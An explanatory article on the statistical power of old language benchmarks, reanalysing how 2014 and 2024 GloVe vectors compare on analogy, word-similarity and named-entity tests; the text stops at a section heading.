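# Can decade-old language datasets still tell newer language representations from older ones?

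## What the tests measure and when a score difference means something

Programs that process language turn each word or text into a list of numbers, called its representation. They base every later prediction on those numbers, such as which words in a news story name a person, which document answers a query, or which word comes next. For more than a decade, researchers have built representations by training on large collections of text and have compared them on shared test sets, or benchmarks. Many of these benchmarks are old. A standard English set for finding names in text consists of news stories from 1996, and the word-pair ratings of WordSim-353 date from 2001. Since then, both the design of representations and the text used to train them have changed greatly. Whether an old test can still detect these changes depends on what it contains and how noisy its scores are.

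### Static vectors and encoders

The older design gives each word one fixed vector, typically a list of 50 to 300 numbers, regardless of the sentence it appears in. Word2vec and GloVe are the best-known families of these static word vectors. In *GloVe*, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) count how often each pair of words occurs within ten words of each other. In their example, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", "gas" is about a twelfth as likely, and "water", which is related to both, is only 1.36 times as likely. Training then adjusts the vectors until the product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of the pair's count. As a result, words that occur near similar words end up with similar vectors.

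This design has two limits that matter for old and new text. Each word has only one vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether it refers to a river or to money. The vocabulary is also fixed. For most of their vectors, Pennington and colleagues kept the 400,000 most frequent words of the training text, and any word outside that list has no vector. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), who retrained GloVe on newer text in *A New Pair of GloVes*, give the example of "covid", which has no entry in the 2014 vectors.

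An encoder is a neural network that takes in a whole sentence and computes a vector for each word from its context, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder on about 3.3 billion words. They hid a random 15% of the text's tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the network predict them from the context on both sides. The vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, and an unfamiliar word is split into several of them. No word is therefore missing, though a name that never occurred in the training text may still get a poor representation. Later encoders use the same approach at a larger scale. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced ModernBERT, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens and can take in 8,192 at once.

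### Testing directly and testing through a task

A direct test uses only the vectors. In an analogy test, each question has the form "Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to what?" The answer is the word whose vector points closest to the direction of the vector for Greece minus the vector for Athens plus the vector for Berlin. The score is accuracy, the share of questions where that word exactly matches the expected one. The analogy set that Pennington and colleagues used has 19,544 questions.

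In a similarity test, people score pairs of words from 0 to 10, and the tester checks whether the angles between the word vectors put the pairs in the same order. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2016) reproduces some ratings from WordSim-353: money–cash 9.15, lad–brother 4.46, development–issue 3.97, stock–jaguar 0.92. The usual score is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the two orders and ignores the sizes of the ratings. It runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (reverse order). If the vectors swap only the middle two of these four pairs, the rank differences are 0, 1, −1 and 0, their squares add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8.

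The other way to test a representation is to use it in a larger system and score that system. The task that recurs most below is named entity recognition (NER), in which a tagger marks the names in a text and sorts them into types such as person, place and organisation. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, by Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, gives the example "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", which contains an organisation, a person and a place. Precision is the share of the tagger's marks that are right, recall is the share of the true names that it found, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A mark counts as right only if both its extent and its type match exactly. A tagger that finds "U.N." and "Baghdad" but misses "Ekeus" has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.80. If it marks "Ekeus" as a place instead, precision also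 drops to 2/3 and F1 to 0.67, so a wrong label lowers F1 more than a missed name does.

Direct tests and task tests can disagree sharply. Pennington and colleagues compared GloVe with HPCA, an earlier method that also works from counts. With vectors of 100 numbers and training collections of the same size, GloVe got 60.3% of the analogies right and HPCA got 10.8%. But on the NER test, with vectors of 50 numbers, HPCA scored slightly higher, 88.7 to 88.3. Faruqui and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found no strong correlation between similarity scores and results in text classification, parsing or sentiment analysis. They recommended comparing vectors on the task they will be used for.

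Following that advice makes it harder to tell how much of a score comes from the representation itself. The NER system in the GloVe experiment also used hand-built features such as spelling patterns, and it reached 85.4 with no word vectors at all, so GloVe contributed only about 3 points to that score. With encoders, researchers can feed the vectors unchanged into a separate system, but more often they fine-tune, which means they continue training the entire network on examples of the task. The score then measures the tuned system and depends only partly on the original representation.

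### A gap and its standard error

A test set is a sample, so different questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error expresses how different. For items marked right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of items. A test has discriminative power for two models if it can show a gap between their scores larger than about two standard errors of that gap (1.96 by convention). Chance alone would produce a gap that large one time in twenty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. A score near 50 has a standard error of 5, so the second model is not reliably better.

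That calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate exams, when in fact both models answered the same items. Hard items tend to be hard for both, and this shared part of the luck cancels when one subtracts one score from the other. What remains is the items on which exactly one of the models is right. If the newer model alone is right on a share q₁ of the items, and the older alone on a share q₂, then the gap is q₁ − q₂ and, in Wang's derivation, its standard error is

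√[(q₁ + q₂ − (q₁ − q₂)²) / n].

Suppose one model scores 91% and another 89% on the same 1,000 items. If the scores are treated as independent, the 2-point gap has a standard error of 1.34 points, so it amounts to 1.5 standard errors. But if only the first model is right on 30 items and only the second is right on 10, the paired standard error is 0.63 points, and the same gap amounts to 3.2 standard errors. The paired calculation requires the models' individual answers, which is a good reason to publish them.

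Pairing makes small tests much more sensitive, but they can still miss small differences. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest significant gap at 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. Averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) calculated how large an improvement must be for a paired test to detect it four times out of five. For SST-2, a sentiment test with 1,821 items, they estimated 1.02 points over the best system of the day, but the improvements papers had claimed on that test averaged 0.57.

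The formulas can also make a test look more precise than it is, because they assume that items are independent, and items often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. When Miller accounted for this grouping in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the standard error tripled. Models that draw their answers partly at random add another source of noise. Two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations.

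F1 and Spearman's correlation are not simple averages over items, so estimating their margins of error takes other methods, usually resampling. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder drew 250 random samples of sentences from each system's output and estimated a margin of about 0.7 F1 points either way for the best system of 2003. Faruqui and colleagues list word similarity test sets that average only 781 pairs, yet they found that researchers using such tests had consistently left out statistical significance.

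### Ranking the best models, and separating generations

People who call a benchmark worn out usually mean that it no longer ranks the best current models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest observable score. (Its saturation index, discussed in a later section, compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the standard error of that gap.) This definition does not cover whether the test can separate an old generation of models from a new one.

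The CoNLL-2003 test set, drawn from 1996 news stories, can still distinguish the best named entity tagger of 2003 from the best of 2021, but it has little room left to rank excellent taggers against each other. In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) relabelled articles from the test set by hand, and their labels matched the official ones with an F1 of 95.46. The best automatic system they knew of, from 2021, scored 94.60. That difference of less than a point is about as large as the sampling margin. The best system of 2003 scored 88.76, nearly 6 points below the 2021 system, and no plausible amount of noise accounts for a gap that large.

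### Four causes of failure

A test can also rank two generations of representations correctly but mismeasure the gap between them. An old test can get either the ranking or the gap wrong, for four reasons that call for different remedies.

The first is the ceiling, the highest attainable score, which is usually below 100% because some official labels are wrong and some items are open to dispute. As models approach it, their scores bunch together, even when the models differ in ability. Harder items or more accurate labels help, but adding more items of the same kind only reduces the noise and leaves the scores just as close together.

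Languages gain new words and names over time, while old ones become rare or change meaning. A test from 1996 contains none of the later additions, so it can't measure whether a newer representation handles them better than an older one. Because of this gap, the two may tie at 60% as easily as at 95%. Carlson and colleagues offer this explanation for why their old and new vectors scored about the same on analogies, which rely on sentence grammar and common words that have hardly changed in ten years.

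Outdated answers are a worse problem because they can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, if a question set from 2015 asks for the British prime minister and accepts only David Cameron, a model trained on text from 2015 gets the point, while a model trained on later text loses it for correctly naming a successor.

Contamination means that a model's training data included test items or close variants of them, so its score partly reflects memory. Contamination usually favors newer models, because they learn from later and larger collections of web text, and the longer a test has been public, the more copies of it are likely to be on the web. Liu and Ritter ruled out contamination in their test of December 2020 news by admitting only models whose training text did not overlap with it in time. A related problem can occur without contamination, because similarity sets have no separate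 portion for development, as Faruqui and colleagues point out. Anyone who adjusts vectors until the score rises is therefore fitting them to the test.

A small gap between an older and a newer model on an old test is compatible with almost any mixture of four effects. A score ceiling and missing vocabulary shrink the gap, outdated answers favour the older model, and contamination favours the newer one. Statistical significance does not identify the cause either, because a contaminated model can outscore another by ten standard errors.

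### How far a few new words can move a score

For missing vocabulary the loss is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of test items with words on which the two models differ, and let d be the newer model's lead on those items. On all other items both models have the same score r. If the newer model scores a on the affected items, the older scores a − d there, and the totals are

newer: p × a + (1 − p) × r

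older: p × (a − d) + (1 − p) × r.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves p × d, so the rarer the affected words are in the test, the smaller the measured lead.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects significance. The test has 5,648 entities, as the CoNLL-2003 English test set does, and a model gets each one either right or wrong. The newer model gets 80% of the affected entities right and the older 40%, so d is 40 points. The models disagree on 4% of the other entities, and each is right on half of those. Whether one model gets an affected entity right is assumed to be independent of whether the other does, so the newer model alone is right on 48% of the affected entities (0.8 × 0.6) and the older alone on 8% (0.2 × 0.4).

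| | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Affected entities | 56 | 282 |
| Only the newer model right | 139 | 243 |
| Only the older model right | 116 | 130 |
| Overall gap | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Paired standard error | 0.28 points | 0.34 points |
| Gap in standard errors | 1.4 | 5.9 |

In both columns, the newer model succeeds twice as often as the older one on the words that matter, but the difference in the first column should still be judged not significant. The difference becomes significant when those words make up about 1.4% of the test, or some 80 entities. An unpaired comparison would be less sensitive. With both models near 90%, its standard error is about 0.56 points, so the two gaps shrink to 0.7 and 3.5 standard errors.

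A test of about 11,000 entities, nearly twice the size, could distinguish the gap in the first column from noise, since noise falls with the square root of n. Choosing text in which the affected words are more frequent is far more effective because it enlarges the gap. But it also changes what the overall score describes, and a tester who hand-picks sentences full of new names can produce almost any gap. The share p should match that of the text on which people will use the model.

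An older representation may also do better on some words, such as names that filled the news in 1996 but may be rarer in recent training text. Each such group of words changes the overall score difference by its share of the items multiplied by the lead on those items. A 40-point lead for the older model on 1% of the items would cancel the newer model's lead in the first column, and the two models would tie on the test despite differing on one item in fifty.

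These figures are optimistic. The CoNLL-2003 test entities come from only 231 articles, and names tend to repeat within an article. If the 56 affected entities are a dozen names repeated several times each, the evidence is closer to a dozen independent observations than to 56. If this grouping doubled the standard error, the 2-point gap would still be about 3 standard errors, and the 0.4-point gap would be about 0.7.

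## Word analogies and word similarity: GloVe vectors from 2014 and 2024

Many people were still using the 2014 GloVe vectors ten years later, although they lacked newer words such as "brexit". Carlson and colleagues therefore trained the same model again on newer text, and the Stanford NLP Group released the new vectors in July 2025. Carlson and colleagues compared the old and new vectors on five word tests published between 2001 and 2014. Both sets of vectors come from the same model, so any real difference in score should come from the training text or its preparation, but the scores are still hard to interpret.

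### Training text and vocabulary

Pennington and colleagues trained the main 2014 vectors on 1.6 billion tokens from Wikipedia and 4.3 billion from Gigaword, an archive of English newswire stories. For the 2024 vectors, Carlson and colleagues used a July 2024 copy of Wikipedia and the same fifth edition of Gigaword, whose stories date from 1994 to 2010. Because Wikipedia had roughly doubled in length since 2014, they included Gigaword twice to restore the balance between the two sources, which brought the total to 11.9 billion tokens. They also trained a second set of vectors on 220 billion tokens from Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models. Web pages make up about two-thirds of that sample and Reddit posts most of the rest.

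For the new Wikipedia/Gigaword vectors, Carlson and colleagues also replaced the fixed vocabulary limit of 400,000 words with a minimum frequency of 20 occurrences, which gave 1,291,146 words. They chose 20 using GloVe-V, a method from *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) that measures how uncertain a GloVe vector is, given the limited number of co-occurrences it is estimated from. If all other vectors stay fixed, the best vector for a word is the solution to a weighted regression on that word's co-occurrence counts, and GloVe-V estimates the uncertainty from the regression's remaining errors. Of the thresholds that Carlson and colleagues tried, 20 brought the trained vectors closest, on average, to these regression solutions.

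The longer list contains more than 700,000 words that the 2014 list lacks, not counting numbers and words in other scripts. Carlson and colleagues picked out 39 of them, including "tiktok", "deepfake", "blockchain" and "zelenskyy". The Dolma vectors also cover informal words such as "situationship" and "clapback". But many of the 700,000 are not new to English. "Microaggression", one of the 39, dates from 1970 but was too rare in the 2014 text to be included in that list of 400,000 words.

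### Five tests from 2001 to 2014

Both analogy sets date from 2013. The Google set contains 10,675 questions on grammar, such as "dance is to dancing as fly is to what?", and 8,869 that its makers labelled semantic. The semantic questions cover a narrower range than that label suggests, with 7,497 on capitals and their countries or American cities and their states, 866 on currencies, and 506 on pairs like boy–girl. The MSR set has 8,000 questions, all on grammar, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?"

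WordSim353 (2001), MEN (2012) and SimLex999 (2014) are word similarity sets with 353, 3,000 and 999 pairs. In WordSim353 and MEN, two words can get a high rating because they belong to the same scene or topic. SimLex999 rates similarity rather than relatedness, so related but unlike things get a low rating. RaRe Technologies, a software company, illustrates the difference with two pairs. Coast–shore is rated 9.10 in WordSim353 and 9.00 in SimLex999, while clothes–closet is rated 8.00 in WordSim353 and 1.96 in SimLex999.

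These are the results for vectors of 300 numbers, as accuracy for the analogy sets and Spearman's correlation for the others:

| Test | Items | 2014 Wikipedia/Gigaword | 2024 Wikipedia/Gigaword | 2024 Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google analogies | 19,544 | 0.717 | 0.718 | 0.708 |
| MSR analogies | 8,000 | 0.614 | 0.594 | 0.623 |
| WordSim353 | 353 | 0.544 | 0.486 | 0.470 |
| SimLex999 | 999 | 0.371 | 0.338 | 0.270 |
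| MEN | 3,000 | 0.737 | 0.690 | 0.651 |

On the Google set, the 2014 and 2024 Wikipedia/Gigaword vectors differ by about 20 questions. On the other four tests, the older vectors score higher than their direct successors. The Dolma vectors come first on MSR and last on all three similarity sets. Carlson and colleagues also trained Wikipedia/Gigaword vectors with 50, 100 and 200 dimensions. The 2014 vectors score higher than the 2024 vectors in all twelve similarity comparisons (four lengths on three sets).

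### How large the gaps are

One can judge the gap between two correlations with Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)]. On this scale, a correlation over n pairs has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), however strong the correlation is, and the difference between two independent correlations has a standard error of √(2/(n − 3)). For MEN, the older vectors' correlation of 0.737 becomes 0.944, and the newer vectors' 0.690 becomes 0.848. The gap is 0.096 and its standard error is √(2/2,997), or 0.026, so the older vectors lead by 3.7 standard errors. The same calculation gives gaps of 1.0 standard errors for WordSim353 and 0.8 for SimLex999.

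By this calculation, one old test clearly separates the two sets of vectors, and the older set does better. The calculation is too cautious, though, because both correlations come from the same word pairs and human ratings. Faruqui and colleagues point to Steiger's test, which allows for this but requires the correlation between the two models' rankings. Carlson and colleagues do not report it. It is probably high, since most of the training text is the same, and the last column below assumes 0.9.

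| Test | Gap on Fisher's scale | Gap in standard errors, if independent | Gap in standard errors, if the two rankings correlate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEN | 0.096 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| WordSim353 | 0.079 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| SimLex999 | 0.038 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

The gap between the 2014 and 2024 vectors is at least two standard errors on WordSim353 if the two models' rankings correlate at about 0.8 or higher, and on SimLex999 if they correlate at about 0.85 or higher. So all three tests may well tell the two sets of vectors apart. A table of each pair's similarity under both models would show whether they do.

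Carlson and colleagues give some of the paired data for analogies. At 50 dimensions, the older vectors alone answered about 1,100 questions correctly, and the newer ones alone about 900. These rounded counts are consistent with the Google scores of 0.462 and 0.455, which differ by about 137 questions. That gap is 1.4 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent, and about 3 with pairing. At 100 dimensions the older vectors lead by much more, 3.0 points on the Google set and 6.4 on MSR, or 6 and 8 standard errors even without pairing. Carlson and colleagues describe the two sets of vectors as roughly equal on analogies, which is fair for the Google set at 200 and 300 dimensions but overrates the new vectors at 100.

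All these figures assume that the items are independent, but analogy questions are far from independent. The 506 questions on common capitals recombine just 23 pairs of city and country (23 × 22 = 506), so a poor vector for one capital can make dozens of answers wrong. If this dependence tripled the standard error, as grouping did for the reading test DROP, the gaps of 6 and 8 standard errors would shrink to 2 and 2.7. Words also recur in the similarity sets, but doubling the standard error would still leave the paired MEN gap above 4.

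Training also adds noise, because GloVe starts from random numbers. Each combination of text and length has only one published set of vectors, so the test cannot measure how much a second run would have differed. The older vectors lead on MEN at all four lengths, each trained in a separate run, so bad luck in a single run is an unlikely explanation. GloVe-V, which estimates margins of error for GloVe vectors, could help further. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* reports that these margins can change conclusions about which words are similar and which model is better. Here, they would show which word pairs changed by more than the uncertainty in the counts could explain.

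### Do stable words explain the result?

Carlson and colleagues expected a tie on analogies because grammar and common words have changed so little. Their error analysis partly supports this. About half of the 1,100 questions that only the older short vectors got right were about geography. In most of the others, the newer vectors gave a near-synonym, such as "cooler" where the expected answer was "colder". The geographical errors are little evidence of missing knowledge. The 2024 vectors correctly matched Bern with Switzerland when the example pair was Cairo and Egypt, but not when it was Kabul and Afghanistan. The 2014 vectors made the same kinds of mistakes, and none of this looks like an effect of language change.

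A few answers in the Google set are out of date. Its currency questions include Latvia's lats, Lithuania's litas and Croatia's kuna, which the euro has since replaced. But currencies make up only 4% of the set, and both sets of vectors were trained mostly on news written before any of the three countries switched.

The newer vectors do worse than the older ones on MEN, which consists of words like "tulip", "potato" and "blue", whose use has hardly changed. Stable words could explain a tie but not this loss, because the earlier formula gives a gap of zero for a test without new words.

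To see where the 2024 vectors did worse, Carlson and colleagues rescaled the human ratings to run from −1 to 1 and looked for pairs on which only one model's similarity was within 0.3 of the rating. On MEN, that was the 2014 model for 197 pairs and the 2024 model for 70. The counts were 43 and 14 on SimLex999, and 24 and 10 on WordSim353. The 2024 vectors did better on near-synonyms such as cemetery–graveyard and gem–jewel, while the 2014 vectors did better on looser connections such as daffodil–tulip, chicken–lamb and plane–car.

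These counts exaggerate the difference in one respect. If all similarities under one model were slightly lower, many pairs would drop out of range, but their order, and therefore the correlation, would stay the same. The correlations did fall, so a uniform shift does not fully explain the difference, but the gap between 197 and 70 does not measure the size of the loss.

The newer vectors also score lower than the older ones on SimLex999, at 0.338 against 0.371. Because SimLex999 ratings separate similarity from relatedness, this result counts against the explanation that WordSim353 and MEN mix the two and so underrate a model that is better at identifying synonyms. Opposites are part of the problem, since they occur in much the same contexts and therefore end up with similar vectors. Six of the ten largest errors of the 2024 vectors were opposites placed too close together, as were all ten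 for the Dolma vectors. The newer vectors also underrated the similarity of some verbs with close meanings, such as deserve–earn and replace–restore.

The effect of vector length is another reason to doubt that changing word use caused the loss. Increasing the length from 200 to 300 numbers raises the MEN score from 0.710 to 0.737 for the 2014 vectors, but only from 0.688 to 0.690 for the 2024 ones. If people had started using "tulip" or "blue" differently, the loss should appear at every length. That the 2024 vectors barely improve with 100 more numbers looks more like a result of how training handled this particular text and vocabulary.

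### How new the 2024 text is

About 74% of the text behind the "2024" vectors comes from Gigaword, which is news from 1994 to 2010. The share in 2014 was about the same, 4.3 billion tokens out of 5.9 billion. Wikipedia's contribution grew from 1.6 billion tokens to about 3.3 billion. If that growth is a fair measure of what is new, only about one in seven tokens in the 2024 corpus comes from text that the 2014 corpus could not have contained. Counting rewrites of old articles would raise this figure somewhat, but it cannot exceed Wikipedia's share of the corpus, which is about a quarter.

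Comparing these two sets is therefore a weak test of how a decade of new text changes word vectors. Pennington and colleagues had already found in 2014 that the choice of text matters for the geographical questions. Vectors trained on Wikipedia alone did better on the semantic half of the Google set than vectors trained on the much larger Gigaword. Pennington and colleagues attributed this to Wikipedia's thorough, regularly updated articles on places. Accuracy on the grammar questions rose steadily with the amount of text.

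Including Gigaword twice affects both the weighting of word pairs and the choice of vocabulary. GloVe gives less weight to word pairs with low counts. A pair with a count x below 100 gets the weight (x/100)^0.75, so doubling a count below 50 multiplies its weight by about 1.7 without adding information. The second copy also means that a word found only in Gigaword needs just ten real occurrences to reach the frequency threshold of 20. With ten words of context on each side, those occurrences supply at most 200 neighbouring words for fitting a vector of 300 numbers, so the vector is bound to be poor. It is unclear whether such words also disturb the vectors of common words. Testing this would require separate runs with one copy of Gigaword and a fixed vocabulary.

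The Dolma vectors avoid the Gigaword problem because most of their text runs up to 2023 or, for the part from the web collection C4, to 2019. They are the best of the three at finding names in recent news but the worst on similarity. Their text is newer, but it also comes from web pages and Reddit instead of edited prose, and the five tests cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

### Candidates and scoring rules

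The vocabulary more than tripled, which may have lowered the 2024 analogy scores. Each added word is another possible answer, and if the vectors stay fixed, extra candidates can only turn right answers into wrong ones. A fair comparison would use the same list of candidate words for both models.

Jastrzebski, Leśniak and Czarnecki (2017) wrote the software that Carlson and colleagues used. In *How to evaluate word embeddings?* they define the answer to an analogy as the best match in the whole vocabulary, but in their own experiments they first cut every vocabulary down to the words that all the models shared. Carlson and colleagues report no such step. A larger vocabulary adds wrong candidates, so the tie on the Google set may hide a small lead for the newer vectors. A large lead is unlikely, because Pennington and colleagues reached 75.0% on the same questions with vectors from a web crawl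 and a vocabulary of about 2 million words. Extra candidates cannot explain the loss on MEN, where the software compares only the two words in each given pair.

*Word Embeddings Benchmarks*, which describes the package, warns that the package's analogy test does not scale vectors to equal length. Unless the user does so, words with long vectors have an advantage. This probably did no harm here, because the 2014 vectors' score of 0.717 matches the 71.7% that Pennington and colleagues originally reported.

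The scores do not match on WordSim353. Pennington and colleagues reported 65.8 for their 300-dimensional vectors, while Carlson and colleagues found 54.4 for the 2014 vectors, probably because Pennington and colleagues first normalised each of the 300 features across the vocabulary. This 11-point difference is almost twice the gap between the 2014 and 2024 vectors, so a comparison of a newly measured score with a published one would reflect differences in scoring more than differences in the vectors.

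When scoring is consistent, better training does raise scores on the old similarity sets. *Corrected CBOW Performs as well as Skip-gram* (İrsoy, Benton and Stratos, 2020) examined CBOW, a word2vec method that learns to predict a word from the average of its neighbours, and found that popular implementations had left out a division by the number of neighbours when updating the vectors. Correcting the error raised scores on the held-out halves of MEN from 69.4 to 74.6 and of WordSim353 from 62.6 to 65.8. Training the corrected version on C4 instead of Wikipedia raised the MEN score to 80.2, although those vectors were also longer and covered more words. The 2024 GloVe vectors scored 69.0 on the full MEN set, so they had plenty of room to improve.

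### What analogy and similarity scores measure

High accuracy on analogies does not require much analogy. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) splits the score into parts. Let b be the vector for Berlin and b* the vector for Germany. Let o₁ be the step from Athens to Greece and o₂ the step from Berlin to Germany. Vector lengths aside, the closeness of the predicted point b + o₁ to the right answer is proportional to

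b·b* + o₁·o₂ + o₁·b.

Only the middle term depends on whether the two steps point in the same direction. The first term is large whenever Berlin and Germany are close, which they will be in any vectors based on co-occurrence. So two models can have the same accuracy even if one encodes the relation between capitals and countries more consistently.

Results also vary with the type of relation and the method used to solve the analogies. The Association for Computational Linguistics page *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)* covers a larger and more balanced successor to the Google set. One set of 300-dimensional vectors listed there ranges from 9% to 61% accuracy, depending on the type of relation. Methods that learn a relation from many example pairs do considerably better than those that use one. The page recommends using analogies to describe vectors rather than to evaluate them.

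Jastrzebski and colleagues found something similar when they trained a small neural network to answer analogy questions. For the relation between an instance and its class, the best accuracy rose from 1% with the usual vector arithmetic to 26%, so the vectors held information that adding and subtracting could not recover. On SimLex999, vectors from a translation system scored higher than GloVe under cosine similarity, which is based on the angle between two vectors, but GloVe scored higher after a regression model was trained on part of the ratings. A lower score for the 2024 vectors could likewise mean that they hold the same information in a form that is harder to recover, which would matter little to a system trained on top of them.

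The human ratings also have weaknesses. Faruqui and colleagues note that in WordSim353, cup–coffee has a higher rating than car–train, although a cup and coffee are quite different things. Bank–money has a rating of 8.5, which is right for a financial institution but wrong for a riverbank. They doubt that anyone can say which kind of similarity word vectors should capture. The tests can therefore detect a change in the vectors between 2014 and 2024 more reliably than they can show that the change is for the worse.

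### Frequency and rare words

Cosine similarity depends partly on how common the words are. Faruqui and colleagues cite a study reporting that the 1,000 nearest neighbours of a word with frequency rank r have an average rank of about 1,000 × r^0.17, which is roughly 2,200 for the 100th most frequent word and 4,800 for the 10,000th. Words of similar frequency lie closer together than their meanings justify. If a word becomes more or less common between two training collections, its similarities can shift even though its meaning has not. SimLex999 includes words from several frequency ranges, but Faruqui and colleagues think this does not remove the distortion.

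The problem persists in encoders. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, took pairs of sentences that share a word and compared BERT's vectors for that word with expert judgments of whether it had the same meaning in both. For the most frequent tenth of the words, the experts saw the same meaning in 54% of the pairs, but a threshold on cosine similarity classified only 25% that way. Adding frequency to cosine hardly improved predictions of human similarity ratings, raising the explained variance from 44.3% to 44.6%. They attribute the underestimate to the vectors of a frequent word spreading over a larger region from one sentence to the next. This explanation can't apply to GloVe, where each word has a single vector. But Zhou and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the nearest neighbours of rare words unreliable in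 static vectors.

Common words dominate most of the older similarity sets, so researchers built others for rare words. The Stanford Rare Word set (RW), from 2013, has 2,034 pairs. Scores on it are low and depend heavily on the training text. Pennington and colleagues got 38.1 with 6 billion tokens and 47.8 with 42 billion, and İrsoy and colleagues went from 45.5 with Wikipedia to 54.8 with C4. Unfortunately, Carlson and colleagues did not use RW, although a vocabulary of 1.29 million words should help more on it than on any other old similarity set. An advantage on RW would show better coverage of rare words but would not reveal much about recent language, since a set from 2013 does not contain "covid" or "brexit" either.

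## The same GloVe vectors on named entities in older and newer text

News from 2020 does contain "covid", so tagging names in recent text should favour newer vectors more than any of the word-pair tests do. Carlson and colleagues compared the 2014 and 2024 vectors on one old test set, CoNLL-2003, and three newer ones. They conclude that the 2024 vectors do about as well on CoNLL-2003 and consistently better on the newer sets. Their scores support the claim about CoNLL-2003 but only part of the claim about the newer sets.

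### One tagger per set of vectors

Carlson and colleagues used Stanza, Stanford's language-processing toolkit, to train a separate tagger for each combination of vectors and training set. They kept the vectors fixed, so training could not improve them. They also left out character language modelling, which uses a network trained on sequences of letters to provide clues from a word's spelling. With everything else equal, a difference in score has to come from the vectors or from chance.

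They scored the taggers trained on CoNLL-2003 on both that dataset's own test news from 1996 and CoNLL++, its counterpart from December 2020. For the other two tests, Worldwide and WNUT17, they trained new taggers on each dataset's training text.

Shan, Bauer and colleagues introduced the Worldwide dataset in *Do "English" Named Entity Recognizers Work Well on Global Englishes?* (2024). They collected 1,075 English-language news articles from Asia, Africa, Latin America, the Middle East, and Indigenous communities in Oceania and Canada. Carlson and colleagues say the articles date from 2023 and come from 47 countries, with no American outlets. The test set has about 15,500 names.

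*Results of the WNUT2017 Shared Task on Novel and Emerging Entity Recognition* (Derczynski, Nichols and colleagues, 2017) describes WNUT17, a set of social media posts for testing how well taggers recognise new or rare names. The organisers' page, WNUT's *Emerging and Rare entity recognition* (2017), lists tweets for training and 1,287 posts from Reddit and StackExchange for testing. Derczynski and colleagues excluded every candidate test post that contained a name from the training tweets, so a tagger can't succeed by memorising names. The test set has only 1,070 names, and the best of the seven systems that competed in 2017 reached an F1 of 41.86.

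### Scores by vector length

Each pair of F1 scores in this table lists the 2014 Wikipedia/Gigaword vectors first and their 2024 successors second.

| Dimensions | CoNLL-2003 | CoNLL++ | Worldwide | WNUT17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.52 / 89.74 | 81.58 / 83.64 | 82.10 / 84.64 | 32.95 / 35.65 |
| 100 | 90.62 / 90.34 | 84.40 / 83.53 | 85.29 / 85.55 | 36.48 / 36.33 |
| 200 | 90.88 / 90.69 | 84.21 / 84.36 | 84.41 / 85.68 | 35.68 / 37.46 |
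| 300 | 90.60 / 90.72 | 84.25 / 84.06 | 84.53 / 84.89 | 36.64 / 37.17 |
| 300, Dolma (2024) | 90.05 | 85.14 | 86.23 | 39.44 |

On CoNLL-2003, the scores of the old and new Wikipedia/Gigaword vectors differ by at most 0.3 points. On CoNLL++, the new vectors are clearly ahead only at 50 dimensions; they lead by 0.15 points at 200 and trail at 100 and 300, although Carlson and colleagues see clear advantages for them on this dataset. On Worldwide, the new vectors score higher at every dimension count, by 0.26 to 2.54 points, and on WNUT17 they score higher at every count except 100. The Dolma vectors score highest on all three newer datasets, but on CoNLL-2003 they beat only the old and new 50-dimensional vectors.

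Several of the smaller leads depend on the scoring rule. The table scores whole names, but Carlson and colleagues also report F1 by word, which gives a tagger partial credit for finding "Thomas-Greenfield" without "Linda". By that measure, the older vectors lead on Worldwide at 100 dimensions (84.58 to 84.25) and on WNUT17 at 300 (33.73 to 33.33), while the newer ones lead on WNUT17 at 100. The Dolma vectors also lose first place on WNUT17, with 34.22 to the 200-dimensional 2024 vectors' 35.63, but stay first on CoNLL++ and Worldwide.

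Missing vocabulary is a poor explanation for the large gains at 50 dimensions, which look like the best evidence for newer text. The 2014 vectors cover the same words at every length. If missing words lowered the older vectors' score on CoNLL++ by 2 points at 50 dimensions, they should lower it by about as much at 100, where the older vectors are ahead by 0.87. A difference in training is at least as plausible, since Carlson and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the vectors) of 0.075 for their 50-dimensional Wikipedia/Gigaword vectors and 0.05 for all the others.

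### Which gaps are larger than the noise

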